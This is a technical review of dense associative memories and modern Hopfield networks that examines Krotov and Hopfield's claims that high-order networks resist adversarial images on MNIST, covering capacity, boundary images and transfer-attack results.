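# Adversarial robustness of dense associative memories and modern Hopfield networks

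## How a dense associative memory classifies images

A dense associative memory (DAM) is a neural network that stores patterns and recovers them from partial or damaged versions. It extends a network that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982. Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, introduced the dense version and used it to recognise handwritten digits. *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs* (Krotov and Hopfield, 2017) reported that some versions of this classifier resist adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately changed, usually slightly, to make a model misclassify them. Ordinary image classifiers often misclassify images after changes that people can hardly see. The 2017 result suggested an unusual remedy, which is to use a steeper mathematical function inside the network, without training on adversarial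 images.

### The classical Hopfield network

A classical Hopfield network has N neurons, each with the value +1 or −1. The list of these values is the network's state, σ. For a black-and-white picture, each neuron stands for one pixel. The network stores K patterns of the same length, the memory vectors ξ¹ to ξᴷ. The overlap between the state and a memory is their inner product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. A perfect match has overlap N, an unrelated random pattern has an overlap near zero, and the exact negative of the memory has overlap −N.

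A single number, the energy, measures how well the state fits the stored patterns as a whole:

$$E = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{\mu=1}^{K}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\xi_i^{\mu}\sigma_i\Big)^2$$

The energy is low when the state matches some memory well. To recall a pattern, the network starts from a damaged copy and updates one neuron at a time. It computes the energy with that neuron at +1 and at −1, with the others fixed, and keeps the value that gives the lower energy. Every flip lowers the energy and the number of states is finite, so the process must stop at a state where no single flip would lower the energy further. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (Dehghani, 2026) gives an example in which a network of 400 neurons stores 18 random patterns and completely restores one of them after 28% of its entries are flipped. A final state's basin of attraction is the set of all starting states that lead to it.

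The argument shows that the process stops, but not that it stops at the right pattern. For example, a state formed by majority vote among three random memories at every neuron has an overlap of about N/2 with each of them. Dehghani explains that this mixture can be stable although nobody stored it. Interference also grows with the number of memories. For random patterns, the classical network fails beyond about 0.138N memories, a limit that Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky derived after Hopfield's 1982 paper. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 28 by 28 pixels. A network with one neuron per pixel has 784 neurons and can store about 108 random patterns.

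Digits are also a harder case than random patterns because they resemble one another. Yampolskaya and Mehta (2025), in *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology*, note that the classical network works poorly on correlated patterns because a state close to one memory also overlaps strongly with several others, and all of them attract it at once.

### A steeper energy

Krotov and Hopfield trace the low capacity to the square in the energy. A square grows slowly enough that many mediocre matches can add up to as much as one good match. Their dense associative memory replaces it with a steeper function:

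$$E = -\sum_{\mu=1}^{K}F_n\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\xi_i^{\mu}\sigma_i\Big),\qquad F_n(x)=\begin{cases}x^n, & x\ge 0\\ 0, & x<0\end{cases}$$

The function F_n is a rectified polynomial that raises positive overlaps to the power n, called the interaction order, and sets negative ones to zero. Replacing F_n with an ordinary square turns the formula into that of the classical network, up to a constant factor. If one memory's overlap is 5% larger than another's, that memory contributes about 10% more to the energy at n = 2 and more than four times as much at n = 30.

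Krotov and Hopfield derive the gain in capacity by comparing signal with noise for plain powers and random patterns. When the network is exactly in one memory and a single neuron flips, the overlap with that memory falls from N to N − 2, so its energy term changes by N^n − (N − 2)^n, or roughly 2nN^(n−1). This change is the signal that holds the neuron in place. The other memories have chance overlaps of order √N with the state, and the same flip changes their terms in random directions. The variance of that noise is about 4n²(2n−3)!!·K·N^(n−1), where (2n−3)!! is the product of the odd numbers up to 2n − 3. The neuron is stable as long as the signal is well above the square root of the variance, which holds while K stays below a constant times N^(n−1). The capacity therefore grows in proportion to N at n = 2, N² at n = 3, and N³ at n = 4.

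These rates assume a small fixed chance of error for each neuron. If every neuron of a pattern has to be right, the limit becomes

$$K_{\max}\approx\frac{1}{2(2n-3)!!}\,\frac{N^{n-1}}{\ln N}$$

For 784 neurons, the formula gives a limit of about 59 patterns at n = 2, about 15,000 at n = 3 and about 2.4 million at n = 4. Krotov and Hopfield checked it in simulations with 100 neurons and 2,000 random memories. For networks of that size, it predicts limits of about 11, 360 and 7,240 at n = 2, 3 and 4. Starting from 10,000 random states, the networks with n = 2 and n = 3 failed to reconstruct the memories. At n = 4 most runs recovered a memory perfectly, and from n = 5 upwards every run ended in one of the memories. The rectified version behaved similarly.

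However, a network that can store many patterns cannot necessarily correct much damage to them. With an exponential function in place of F_n, up to about 2^(N/2) random patterns can be stable. Krotov, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *Modern Methods in Associative Memory*, say this model has large basins of attraction, while Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, write that the radius of attraction vanishes at that capacity. The difference, according to Dehghani, is that a pattern can be stable at nearly that load, but the network can store fewer patterns if it must also correct a given share of wrong entries.

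### Classification as completion of a pattern

A dense associative memory used as a classifier represents an image and its label as a single vector. A new image is then a pattern with its label missing. The network holds the image fixed and searches for the label that gives the lowest energy.

Krotov and Hopfield illustrate this with a small example, the logical rule "exclusive or". The output z is +1 if the inputs x and y differ and −1 if they agree. The four possible cases are stored as four memories in a network of three neurons. If both inputs are +1, the overlaps with the memories are 3, −1, −1 and −1 for z = −1, and −3, 1, 1 and 1 for z = +1. The squares add up to 12 in both cases, so the quadratic energy is the same for either output. The cubes add up to 24 for z = −1 and −24 for z = +1, so the cubic energy is lower for the correct output, z = −1. Rectification gives the correct output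 even at n = 2, because it drops the negative overlaps and the squares then add up to 9 for z = −1 and 3 for z = +1.

The digit classifier works on the same principle with 784 pixel neurons and ten label neurons. The pixel neurons take the grey values of the image, which Krotov and Hopfield map onto the range from −1 to +1, and they never change. All ten label neurons start at −1, or "off". There are 2,000 memories, and each has 784 pixel entries and ten label entries. The output for class α is

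$$Y_\alpha=\tanh\Big[\beta\sum_{\mu=1}^{K}\Big(F_n(S^{\mu}_{\alpha}+\xi^{\mu}_{\alpha})-F_n(S^{\mu}_{\alpha}-\xi^{\mu}_{\alpha})\Big)\Big],\qquad S^{\mu}_{\alpha}=\sum_{i}\xi^{\mu}_{i}v_i-\sum_{\gamma\neq\alpha}\xi^{\mu}_{\gamma}$$

Here v is the image, and S is the overlap of memory μ with all the pixels and the nine label neurons other than α, which are set to "off". The term with the plus sign is for neuron α being on, and the term with the minus sign is for it being off. Their difference is the amount by which this memory lowers the energy when neuron α switches on. The formula adds up these differences over all memories, and tanh maps the total to a value between −1 and +1, with the constant β setting how steeply tanh rises. The predicted class is the one with the largest output.

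The classifier updates each label neuron exactly once, rather than running until the network settles. Krotov and Hopfield argue that one update is usually enough to reach the nearby energy minimum when n is large and the tanh is steep. The pixels stay fixed, so the classifier does not repair damaged images, which is the task Hopfield networks are best known for.

The memories start as random numbers rather than copies of training images. Backpropagation, the standard gradient method for training neural networks, then adjusts all their entries to reduce the error on the training set. The error measure is the gap between output and target, raised to the power 2m, so a large m puts most of the weight on examples that the network gets badly wrong. Krotov and Hopfield write that this tends to push the decision boundary away from barely correct examples. They used m between 2 and 4 for small n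 and m of about 30 for n = 20 and n = 30, and they also set the slope β differently. Their n = 2 and n = 30 networks therefore differ in training as well as in n, and training at n = 30 pushes the boundary much harder. Test error on clean digits hardly changes, staying between 1.4% and 1.8% from n = 2 to n = 30 in Krotov and Hopfield's 2017 paper.

### The equivalent network with one hidden layer

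The update above looks unlike an ordinary neural network, but for small label values it turns into one. Start the label neurons at −ε instead of −1 and let ε shrink. The difference between the two energy terms becomes a derivative, and with a suitable choice of β the output is approximately

$$Y_\alpha\approx\tanh\Big[\sum_{\mu=1}^{K}\xi^{\mu}_{\alpha}\,f\Big(\sum_i\xi^{\mu}_i v_i\Big)\Big],\qquad f=F_n'$$

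This is a feedforward network with K hidden units and activation function f. Each memory supplies the weights of one hidden unit, with its pixel entries as the incoming weights and its label entries as the outgoing weights. At n = 2, the derivative of the rectified square is, up to a factor of 2, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. ReLUs are standard in deep networks, so the DAM with n = 2 can stand in for a conventional classifier in comparisons. At n = 30, the activation grows as the 29th power of its input.

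The approximation requires the pixels to contribute far more to each overlap than the labels do, which Krotov and Hopfield expect for most common problems. It may still omit something that matters for robustness. In 2017 they also tested ordinary networks with higher-degree rectified polynomials as activations. These did better than ReLU networks on adversarial images but worse than DAMs with the full update. Steepness alone therefore did not account for all the results, and the paper leaves the reason open.

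### Features and prototypes

Raising the order n changes which memories determine the answer, because it gives more weight to the closest matches. Suppose two memories of class A each have overlap 3 with an image, and one memory of class B has overlap 4. At n = 2, the energy terms add up to 9 + 9 = 18 for class A and 16 for class B, so the network chooses A. At n = 3, they add up to 27 + 27 = 54 for class A and 64 for class B, so it chooses B.

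The classifier's own update uses differences of energy terms, which grow roughly as the power n − 1, so the winner changes at a value of n that is one higher. The right-hand column below assumes that each memory has a label entry of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other.

| Interaction order | Energy terms, A : B | Differences in the label update, A : B |
|---|---|---|
| n = 2 | 18 : 16 | 24 : 16 |
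| n = 3 | 54 : 64 | 112 : 98 |
| n = 4 | 162 : 256 | 480 : 544 |

At n = 30, one memory with overlap 4 contributes as much to the energy as about 5,600 memories with overlap 3.

Training produces different kinds of memories at small and large n. In the feature regime, at small n, many memories contribute to each decision. Krotov and Hopfield found that at n = 2 and n = 3 the memories do not look like digits, and most have positive label entries for three to five classes. In the prototype regime, at large n, a single memory that resembles a whole example of a class determines the decision. At n = 30 most memories look like whole digits or large parts of digits, and more than 40% of the memories support a single class. The digit-like memories are blurred composites rather than copies of training images. Many have near-zero entries around the strokes, so line thickness has little effect on the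 energy.

Krotov and Hopfield also counted, for each test image, how many memories contribute more than 0.9 times as much as the strongest one. At n = 2, many memories often pass this threshold. At n = 30, only the strongest memory does for more than 8,000 of the 10,000 test images. Part of this shift would occur with any set of memories, because for equal label entries, passing the threshold requires an overlap within about 10% of the largest at n = 2 and within about 0.4% at n = 30. The pictures of the memories and the number of classes they support are better evidence that training found a different solution.

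The link between low order and feature matching may also depend on the learning rule. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024) studies networks that learn by adding up correlations between neurons and contrasts its prototype results with the feature matching that Krotov and Hopfield saw in networks trained by backpropagation.

### The continuous version and attention

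A network of +1s and −1s does not fit easily into a deep network, which needs smooth functions for training. Ramsauer and colleagues therefore defined a version whose state x can be any vector of real numbers. It is the modern Hopfield network in the narrower sense of the term, which some authors also use for DAMs. Its energy is, up to a constant,

$$E=-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{\mu=1}^{K}\exp\big(\beta\,\xi^{\mu}\!\cdot x\big)+\frac{1}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2$$

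The first part, the log-sum-exp function, rewards large overlaps with an exponential in place of a power. The second part keeps the state from growing without limit. One update replaces the state with a weighted average of the memories:

$$x_{\text{new}}=\sum_{\mu=1}^{K}p_\mu\,\xi^{\mu},\qquad p_\mu=\frac{\exp(\beta\,\xi^{\mu}\!\cdot x)}{\sum_{\nu}\exp(\beta\,\xi^{\nu}\!\cdot x)}$$

The weights p are the softmax of the overlaps, so they are positive and add up to 1. The constant β is the inverse temperature and plays much the same role as the interaction order. It is unrelated to the slope of tanh in the digit classifier, which is also written β. With overlaps 3, 3 and 4 as before, the memory with overlap 4 receives 36% of the weight at β = 0.1, 58% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 5. Ramsauer and colleagues accordingly find three kinds of stable state: an average over all memories, averages over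 groups of similar memories, and states close to a single memory. For well-separated memories, one update typically lands very near the stored pattern, and the number of random patterns the network can store grows exponentially with the dimension.

The same update is the attention operation of transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Attention takes the inner product of a query vector with each of a set of key vectors, converts these products into weights with a softmax, and uses the weights to average a set of value vectors. The two formulas coincide if the state is the query, the memories are both keys and values, and β is 1/√d for vectors of dimension d. Dehghani stresses that this equivalence is narrow. Transformers generally learn separate projections for keys and values, add many other operations, and pass their input through a fixed stack of different layers,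 whereas a Hopfield network repeats one update until it settles. Results about one Hopfield update therefore do not carry over to whole transformers. But because the update is differentiable and usually needs only one step, it can serve as a trainable module in a deep network, called a Hopfield layer.

### Attackers and budgets

Small changes can add up across an image because an overlap is a sum over all pixels. For a memory whose 784 pixel entries all have size 0.5, changing every pixel of the image by 0.1 typically moves the overlap by about 1.4 if the signs of the changes are random. If someone chooses each sign to match the memory, the overlap moves by about 39. A classifier can therefore tolerate a lot of random noise and still misclassify an image after a deliberate change of the same size.

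An attacker who knows more about the target model can choose the signs better. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's parameters and computes its gradients, which measure how each pixel affects the output. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial images on another model and applies them unchanged to the target. This can work because different models often make the same mistakes, but it is a less severe test because it doesn't exploit weaknesses specific to the target.

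The perturbation budget is the largest change that the attacker may make to an image, measured in a stated norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Changing every pixel of an MNIST image by 0.1 gives an L∞ norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 2.8, so a budget is hard to interpret without its norm. The budget also depends on the pixel scale, because a change of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 equals a change of 0.2 on the scale from −1 to +1 that Krotov and Hopfield used.

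A common white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at the original image or at a random point near it and repeats the step

$$x\leftarrow \Pi\big(x+a\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big)$$

where L is the model's loss for the correct label and a is a small step size. The gradient gives the direction in which each pixel raises the loss. The projection Π then moves any pixel that has gone too far back inside the budget and the permitted range of grey values. This form is for an L∞ budget; other norms need a different step and projection. The method depends on gradients that point somewhere useful, so its failure to find an adversarial image does not prove that none exists.

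A claim of robustness is meaningful only if it specifies an attacker and a budget, which limits how much the attacker may change the image. No attack can succeed with a budget of zero, while an attacker with an unlimited budget can replace a picture of a 3 with a picture of an 8. Ramsauer and colleagues, citing Krotov and Hopfield, write that the energy function of these networks "makes them robust against adversarial attacks", but they specify neither attacker nor budget. Dehghani warns against extending the result to arbitrary networks with steep activations. Researchers in this field also use "robust" for several different abilities: withstanding a direct attack, resisting adversarial images built on another model, tolerating random noise, and restoring a stored pattern from a damaged one. Krotov and Hopfield's 2017 experiments set no budget. Their procedure moves an image along the gradient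 until the label changes, however large the total change becomes.

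## Images generated from noise and at the decision boundary

Krotov and Hopfield (2017) describe two experiments that need only one trained network at a time. In the first, they change random noise until the network confidently labels it as a digit, and in the second, they change a real digit until the network scores two classes equally. In both cases, they want to know what the resulting picture looks like to a person.

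Krotov and Hopfield trained four networks on MNIST. The networks have no information about which pixels are neighbours, so training would work equally well if the pixels of every image were shuffled in the same way. The error rates on the 10,000 clean test images are 1.51% at n = 2, 1.44% at n = 3, 1.61% at n = 20 and 1.80% at n = 30. Krotov and Hopfield cite 1.6% as the best result for standard networks trained with backpropagation alone. All four networks are near or below that rate, so poor accuracy cannot explain the differences between the images they produce.

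### Changing the image instead of the weights

Training changes the weights and leaves the images alone. To generate an image, Krotov and Hopfield do the reverse. For each class α, they define an objective that depends on the image v:

$$C^{\alpha}(v)=\sum_{\gamma=1}^{10}\big(Y_\gamma(v)-t_\gamma\big)^{2m},\qquad t_\gamma=\begin{cases}+1,&\gamma=\alpha\\-1,&\gamma\neq\alpha\end{cases}$$

The objective is zero when the output for class α is +1 and the other nine outputs are −1, which is the most confident answer the network can give. The appearance of the image plays no part in it. They then lower the objective by repeating the step

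$$v\leftarrow v-\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert},\qquad g=\nabla_v C^{\alpha}$$

Dividing the gradient by its length gives every step the same length, ε, so the image keeps moving even where the gradient is very small. This is relevant to whether steep networks merely hide their gradients. After T steps, the image is at most Tε from its starting point in L2 distance, and closer if the path bends. The paper doesn't report the value of ε or any measured distances.

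The form of the gradient explains much of what the experiments found. Differentiating the classifier's output for class α with respect to pixel i gives

$$\frac{\partial Y_\alpha}{\partial v_i}=\beta\,(1-Y_\alpha^2)\sum_{\mu=1}^{K}\xi^{\mu}_i\Big[F_n'(S^{\mu}_\alpha+\xi^{\mu}_\alpha)-F_n'(S^{\mu}_\alpha-\xi^{\mu}_\alpha)\Big]$$

The objective combines such terms from all ten outputs, so each step adds a weighted sum of the memories to the image, some with negative weights. The weights depend on the bracket, which at n = 2 equals 4ξ_α for every memory whose two arguments are positive. These memories all contribute in proportion to their label entries, regardless of how well they match the image. At n = 30, the bracket grows roughly as the 28th power of the overlap, so a memory whose overlap is 10% larger than another's gets about 14 times the weight if their label entries are equal.

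### Starting from noise

Krotov and Hopfield start with an image of Gaussian noise centred on zero, which is mid-grey for these networks. They run ten descents from it, one for each class, until the image stops changing.

At n = 2 and n = 3, the descents end in speckled patterns known as rubbish images, which the network classifies as digits with high confidence although people cannot recognise them. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had described such images for deep networks in 2015. The speckle fades as n rises, and at n = 20 and n = 30 the descents end in recognisable digits, which Krotov and Hopfield consider good enough to pass for a person's handwriting. They had trained the networks only to label digits.

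The gradient makes this result less surprising. At n = 30, a few digit-like memories dominate each step, so the image fills with the strokes of a digit, while at n = 2 each step mixes many memories that don't look like digits. The experiment also shows that the n = 30 mixture still looks like a digit when the descent ends, which does not necessarily follow from the memories looking like digits.

In the abstract, Krotov and Hopfield make the stronger claim that, at large n, the minima of the objective are free from rubbish images. Their evidence is descents from mid-grey noise, including 1,000 images per network that they also used in their cross-model tests. They searched only one region of the space of possible images, and descents from strong black-and-white noise or from pictures of letters might end elsewhere.

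A network can also give a confident label to an image that is not at a minimum. Krotov and Hopfield showed the final image of each descent, but a network may already be confident at an earlier stage, before the strokes are recognisable. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, ran a similar test in which they started from noise and raised the probability of a chosen label to at least 90%. Both an ordinary convolutional network and a network trained on adversarial images gave that probability to unrecognisable images. DAMs with n = 20 and n = 30 gave low confidence to the speckled images from n = 2 and n = 3, but this rules out only one kind of rubbish image.

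### Starting from a test image

In the second experiment, the descent starts from a clean test image. Suppose a network's top choice for the image is 3 and its second choice is 8. Krotov and Hopfield lower the objective for 8 step by step, and the objective for 3 rises. The boundary image is the image at which the two objectives become equal.

This point lies exactly on the decision boundary. The other eight classes have the target −1 in both objectives, so their terms cancel when the objectives are equal. What remains is

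$$(1-Y_3)^{2m}+(1+Y_8)^{2m}=(1+Y_3)^{2m}+(1-Y_8)^{2m}$$

The expression (1 + y)^{2m} − (1 − y)^{2m} always rises with y, so the equation holds only if the outputs for 3 and 8 are the same. The network then has no preference between the two labels, and neither is the wrong one by its own scores. (If a third class scored higher at that point, the image would not be on the boundary after all, but the paper mentions no such cases.)

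The most common way of making adversarial images at the time was the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount, in whichever direction raises the loss. It can stop short of the decision boundary or overshoot it, depending on the step size. Krotov and Hopfield's procedure is slower but gets within one small step of the boundary.

Krotov and Hopfield continue past the boundary until the objective for the second choice reaches zero. For each network, the paper shows three triplets, each with a clean image, a boundary image and a final image. At n = 2 and n = 3, the boundary image looks almost the same as the clean one with a little speckle, and the speckle does not resemble the second digit. At n = 30, it looks either like two digits morphed together or like the original digit with a faint "ghost" of the second. The final images also look more like digits as n increases.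 They write that, to the best of their knowledge, aiming at a label other than the second choice does not change the results qualitatively.

The gradient formula leads one to expect these ghosts. At large n, each step mainly adds the 8-like memories that match the image best and subtracts the corresponding 3-like memories, so an 8 appears while the 3 fades.

However, the procedure follows the gradient towards one class and finds only one boundary point. A closer one may lie in a different direction, so the length of the change would be only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary. Krotov and Hopfield did not report this length.

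### The claim about human perception

According to the abstract, boundary images at large n "look ambiguous to human subjects" and share aspects of both classes. Krotov and Hopfield mean that a large-n network changes its answer only once the image has changed so much that a person would hesitate too, not that small changes can fool people. In their introduction, they describe an ideal classifier as one that changes its label only after a substantial deformation that people can recognise as a move towards the other class.

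The 2017 preprint reports no experiment with human subjects. It shows and describes twelve triplets but does not explain how Krotov and Hopfield selected the digits. Readers will probably agree that the images at n = 30 contain parts of two digits. But a morph between a 3 and an 8 looks ambiguous over a stretch of the path, so a picture from the crossing point cannot show that the network's boundary is also the boundary for people. Testing this would require showing people images from several points on each path and checking whether their answers switch near the crossing.

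Krotov and Hopfield kept the sentence about human subjects in the abstract when they published the paper in *Neural Computation* in 2018. In the introduction and conclusion of that version, they mention neither an experiment with people nor a measured size of the changes. They changed the abstract's last sentence, where they had concluded in the preprint that DAMs with higher-order energies are closer to human visual perception than networks with ReLUs, and concluded instead that these DAMs are more robust to adversarial and rubbish inputs. They still make the comparison with human vision in the introduction, with the qualification "at least on a simple MNIST data set", and in the conclusion, where they also limit it to MNIST.

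The new ending is easier to test than the old one, but it depends on what "robust" means. The descents from noise support it for one kind of rubbish image, and the boundary images support it for direct attacks only as far as one can judge the size of a change by eye.

In *Adversarial Examples*, a survey of attacks and defences, Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) summarise the preprint as proposing that DAMs are closer to human perception and therefore more robust, and object that "the statements are not empirically supported". This is correct for human perception, because the preprint contains no data from people. It is also largely correct for direct attacks, because the procedure always reaches a boundary and the preprint does not report the distance to it. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* likewise notes that networks with high n are still fooled by their own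 adversarial images.

The objection is too broad when applied to the whole paper. Krotov and Hopfield measured whether adversarial images transfer between networks, using 10,000 images from each of the four. The survey is also inconsistent, because a page later Serban and colleagues credit Krotov and Hopfield with making ordinary networks more robust by replacing ReLUs with higher-degree rectified polynomials. The preprint reports that observation in one sentence, without numbers, so it has much weaker support than the transfer result.

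### What a class-like change shows

The ghost images resemble an effect seen in networks trained on adversarial images. In an ordinary network, the gradient with respect to the pixels usually looks like noise. After adversarial training, it often looks like parts of an object, and researchers then call it perceptually aligned. Robust networks often have perceptually aligned gradients, but having them does not guarantee that a network is robust.

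A simple classifier shows why this does not follow. Let its score be w·v + b, where w is the average 8 minus the average 3, and let it answer "8" if the score is positive. The gradient is w for every image, so it always looks like an 8 with a 3 subtracted from it. The L2 distance from an image v to the boundary is

$$d=\frac{|w\cdot v+b|}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

Changing b can move the boundary arbitrarily close to a given image without changing the gradient. The picture shows the direction in which the classifier's answer changes, but not how far an image must move in that direction to change it.

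The size of a perturbation is also hard to judge by eye. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, changing 28 pixels by 0.53 gives about the same L2 norm as changing all 784 by 0.1. The first change can be a clearly visible grey stroke, while the second is a faint speckle over the whole image. A ghost digit at n = 30 may therefore have no larger an L2 norm than the speckle at n = 2.

Schott and colleagues measured such distances for several other classifiers on MNIST. They attacked each classifier with many methods, kept the smallest successful change to each image and took the median over all images. Some methods use the target's gradients or estimate them from its outputs, while others reuse images made to fool a substitute model or use only the predicted labels. The table gives results for four of the classifiers, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. Nearest neighbour gives an image the label of the most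 similar training image. Madry and colleagues trained the adversarial network to withstand L∞ changes of up to 0.3. Analysis by synthesis, Schott and colleagues' own method, learns a separate generative model of each digit and chooses the digit whose model fits the image best.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Median L2 distance | Median L∞ distance | Appearance of the smallest L2 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
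| Ordinary convolutional network | 99.1% | 1.1 | 0.08 | Almost imperceptible |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 1.5 | 0.19 | Some images lie between two digits |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 1.4 | 0.34 | Clearly visible, but with little meaning |
| Analysis by synthesis | 99.0% | 2.3 | 0.23 | Often between two digits |

Nearest neighbour and the adversarially trained network have almost the same median L2 distance, but only nearest neighbour produces images that lie between digits. In L∞, the adversarially trained network withstands much larger changes than nearest neighbour, although its adversarial images mean little to people. On MNIST, then, class-like adversarial images do not require a large margin, and a large margin in one norm does not guarantee them. Schott and colleagues judged how the images looked by eye, as Krotov and Hopfield had done, and did not test this with participants.

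The nearest-neighbour result is especially relevant because a DAM becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier as n goes to infinity, as Krotov and Hopfield point out in the journal version. They argue that n should be large but finite, because the limiting classifier generalises poorly. The distance of 1.5 comes from a search through 60,000 training images, so it does not carry over to a network with n = 30 and 2,000 learned memories. But the comparison shows that prototype matching can produce in-between images at a distance only about a third larger than an ordinary network's.

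These measurements also show that relying on one attack can overstate robustness. For the adversarially trained network, a repeated gradient attack gave a median L2 distance of 4.8, but the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted labels, reduced it to 1.4. An attack gives only an upper limit on the smallest change that alters the answer, and the gradient attack's limit was more than three times too high. For analysis by synthesis, Schott and colleagues also calculated a lower limit, which averaged 0.69 over the test set. Changes smaller than an image's lower limit cannot alter the answer, provided that the optimisation inside the classifier finds the best match for each class. Krotov and Hopfield's boundary images come from one gradient procedure and provide neither an upper nor a lower limit.

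### Tests with people

Elsayed and colleagues (2018) studied whether small changes to an image can mislead people who see it only briefly. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites that study among the evidence that changes designed to mislead networks can systematically shift people's choices in controlled conditions. It also describes a 2024 study by Gaziv and colleagues, in which changes computed on ordinary networks did not affect human perception, while changes with a small norm computed on specially robust networks disrupted it strongly. If a small change in the right direction can alter what people see, then even a sound finding that people are unsure about a boundary image would not prove that the image is far from the original.

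Wei and colleagues ran the kind of experiment needed to test the claim about boundary images, but with other classifiers. They generated some digits to make a single classifier assign equal probabilities to two chosen digits, and others to make two classifiers disagree confidently, for example with one classifying the image as a 3 and the other as a 7. A diffusion model, which turns noise into images step by step, kept the results close to real handwriting. They added it because images from network boundaries are often so noisy that people have trouble recognising them.

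Each of 400 participants was asked to name the digit in 500 images, with all ten digits as possible answers. Excluding the 154 who failed control trials left 116,715 answers to 19,943 images. An image counted as a success if at least 80% of its answers named either of the two target digits and each target received at least 10%. If it met the 80% condition but one target received less than 10%, it counted as a bias. All other images counted as failures.

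Successes and biases together made up close to 80% of the images, so people usually saw at least one of the intended digits. But biases include images for which everyone gave the same answer. The threshold for a success is also low, since each image received about six answers on average, and one person who disagrees with five others already accounts for 17%. By another measure, people clearly disagreed on more than half of the images. Images on a network's boundary are therefore often, but far from always, ambiguous to people, even when a diffusion model makes them look natural.

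Wei and colleagues also compared how uncertain networks and people were about the same images. For VGG, a standard convolutional network, the rank correlation was only 0.08, so the network's uncertainty barely predicted which images people would disagree about. After they trained it further on people's answers, the correlation rose to 0.74. The low initial correlation may be partly because many of the images were meant to make a network uncertain, so the network's uncertainty varied little among them.

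None of the five classifiers in this comparison was a DAM. If a similar test of a DAM found its boundary images at n = 30 to be as ambiguous, the result would be notable because Krotov and Hopfield used only the classifier's gradient, with no generative model to keep the images natural. The test would need more answers per image than Wei and colleagues collected to locate the point where opinion divides equally. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025), a study of facial expressions, came closer to having enough, with 22,450 trials by 66 participants on 1,678 images, or about 13 answers per image.

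## Transfer of adversarial images between models of different interaction order

Krotov and Hopfield also ran transfer attacks between DAMs of different interaction order. Each network served in turn as the surrogate, the model on which the attacker builds the images. Their 2017 paper reports error rates under attack only for these tests.

### Error rates across the four networks

For each network, the descent started from each of the 10,000 MNIST test images, moved towards the class that network ranked second, and stopped one step past the network's own decision boundary. All four networks then classified all four resulting sets of images. The table gives their error rates on these sets and on the clean test set.

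| Images made with | Error at n = 2 | Error at n = 3 | Error at n = 20 | Error at n = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 1.51% | 1.44% | 1.61% | 1.80% |
| n = 2 | 98.9% | 50.7% | 9.07% | 3.44% |
| n = 3 | 33.9% | 99% | 8.71% | 3.32% |
| n = 20 | 45.3% | 63.7% | 98.9% | 5.77% |
| n = 30 | 37.6% | 48.3% | 56.9% | 98.8% |

Each network misclassifies about 99% of its own adversarial images, by design. The rate is below 100% because when a network misclassifies a clean digit, the correct label often ranks second, and the descent then changes the wrong answer to the right one.

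The n = 30 network correctly classifies about 97% of the adversarial images made with the n = 2 and n = 3 networks. It misclassifies 1.80% of clean digits, so these attacks add only about 1.6 percentage points to its error. They add about 7 points to the error of the n = 20 network. Transfer works well in the opposite direction. The n = 2 network misclassifies 37.6% of the images made with the n = 30 network, and the n = 3 network misclassifies 48.3%.

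The difference between features and prototypes explains only part of the table. The networks with n = 20 and n = 30 both rely on prototypes, yet images from n = 20 raise the error at n = 30 only to 5.77%, while images from n = 30 raise the error at n = 20 to 56.9%. Vulnerability also does not fall steadily with n, since images from n = 20 and n = 30 fool the n = 3 network more often than the n = 2 network. With 10,000 images per entry, these differences are too large to be sampling noise. But Krotov and Hopfield report only one network for each n, and a second training run might give different numbers.

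### What a failed transfer implies

A simple geometric model shows why transfer can fail. Suppose that near some image the decision boundaries of the source and the target are flat, at distances d_s and d_t, and that the shortest directions to them form an angle θ. Moving the image straight to the source's boundary brings it closer to the target's boundary by d_s cos θ. An image just past the source's boundary therefore fools the target only if

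$$d_s\cos\theta > d_t$$

If d_s is 1 and d_t is 2, the transfer fails even when both directions are the same, because the target's boundary is too far away. If d_s is still 1 but d_t is 0.5 and the angle is 70°, the transfer also fails, because cos 70° is about 0.34, which is less than 0.5. In this second case, though, a white-box attack would need only half as large a change to fool the target as to fool the source. A low transfer rate alone doesn't show which case applies.

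In the flat model, an adversarial image can transfer from n = 30 to n = 2 only if the boundary at n = 30 is further away than the one at n = 2. The successful transfers in the table are therefore some further evidence of a wider margin at n = 30 for roughly a third of the images. However, real boundaries are curved, and the descent at n = 30 may take a longer route than necessary. Without the assumption of flat boundaries, a successful transfer shows only that the n = 2 boundary is no further away than the distance the image moved.

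Measuring how far each adversarial image is from its original would help to separate the effect of a change's size from that of its direction. One could stretch each change made with n = 2 to the length of the corresponding change made with n = 30 and classify the resulting image with the n = 30 network. If the stretched changes often fooled the network, the unstretched ones were mostly too small, and if they rarely did, the changes mostly pointed in the wrong direction.

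### Stronger transfer attacks

An adversarial image just past the source model's decision boundary transfers poorly, because a model with a slightly different boundary can still classify it correctly. *TREND* (2020) found this problem with DeepFool, an attack that searches for the nearest boundary. DeepFool's images transferred less well than PGD's because they were low-confidence images tailored to one network.

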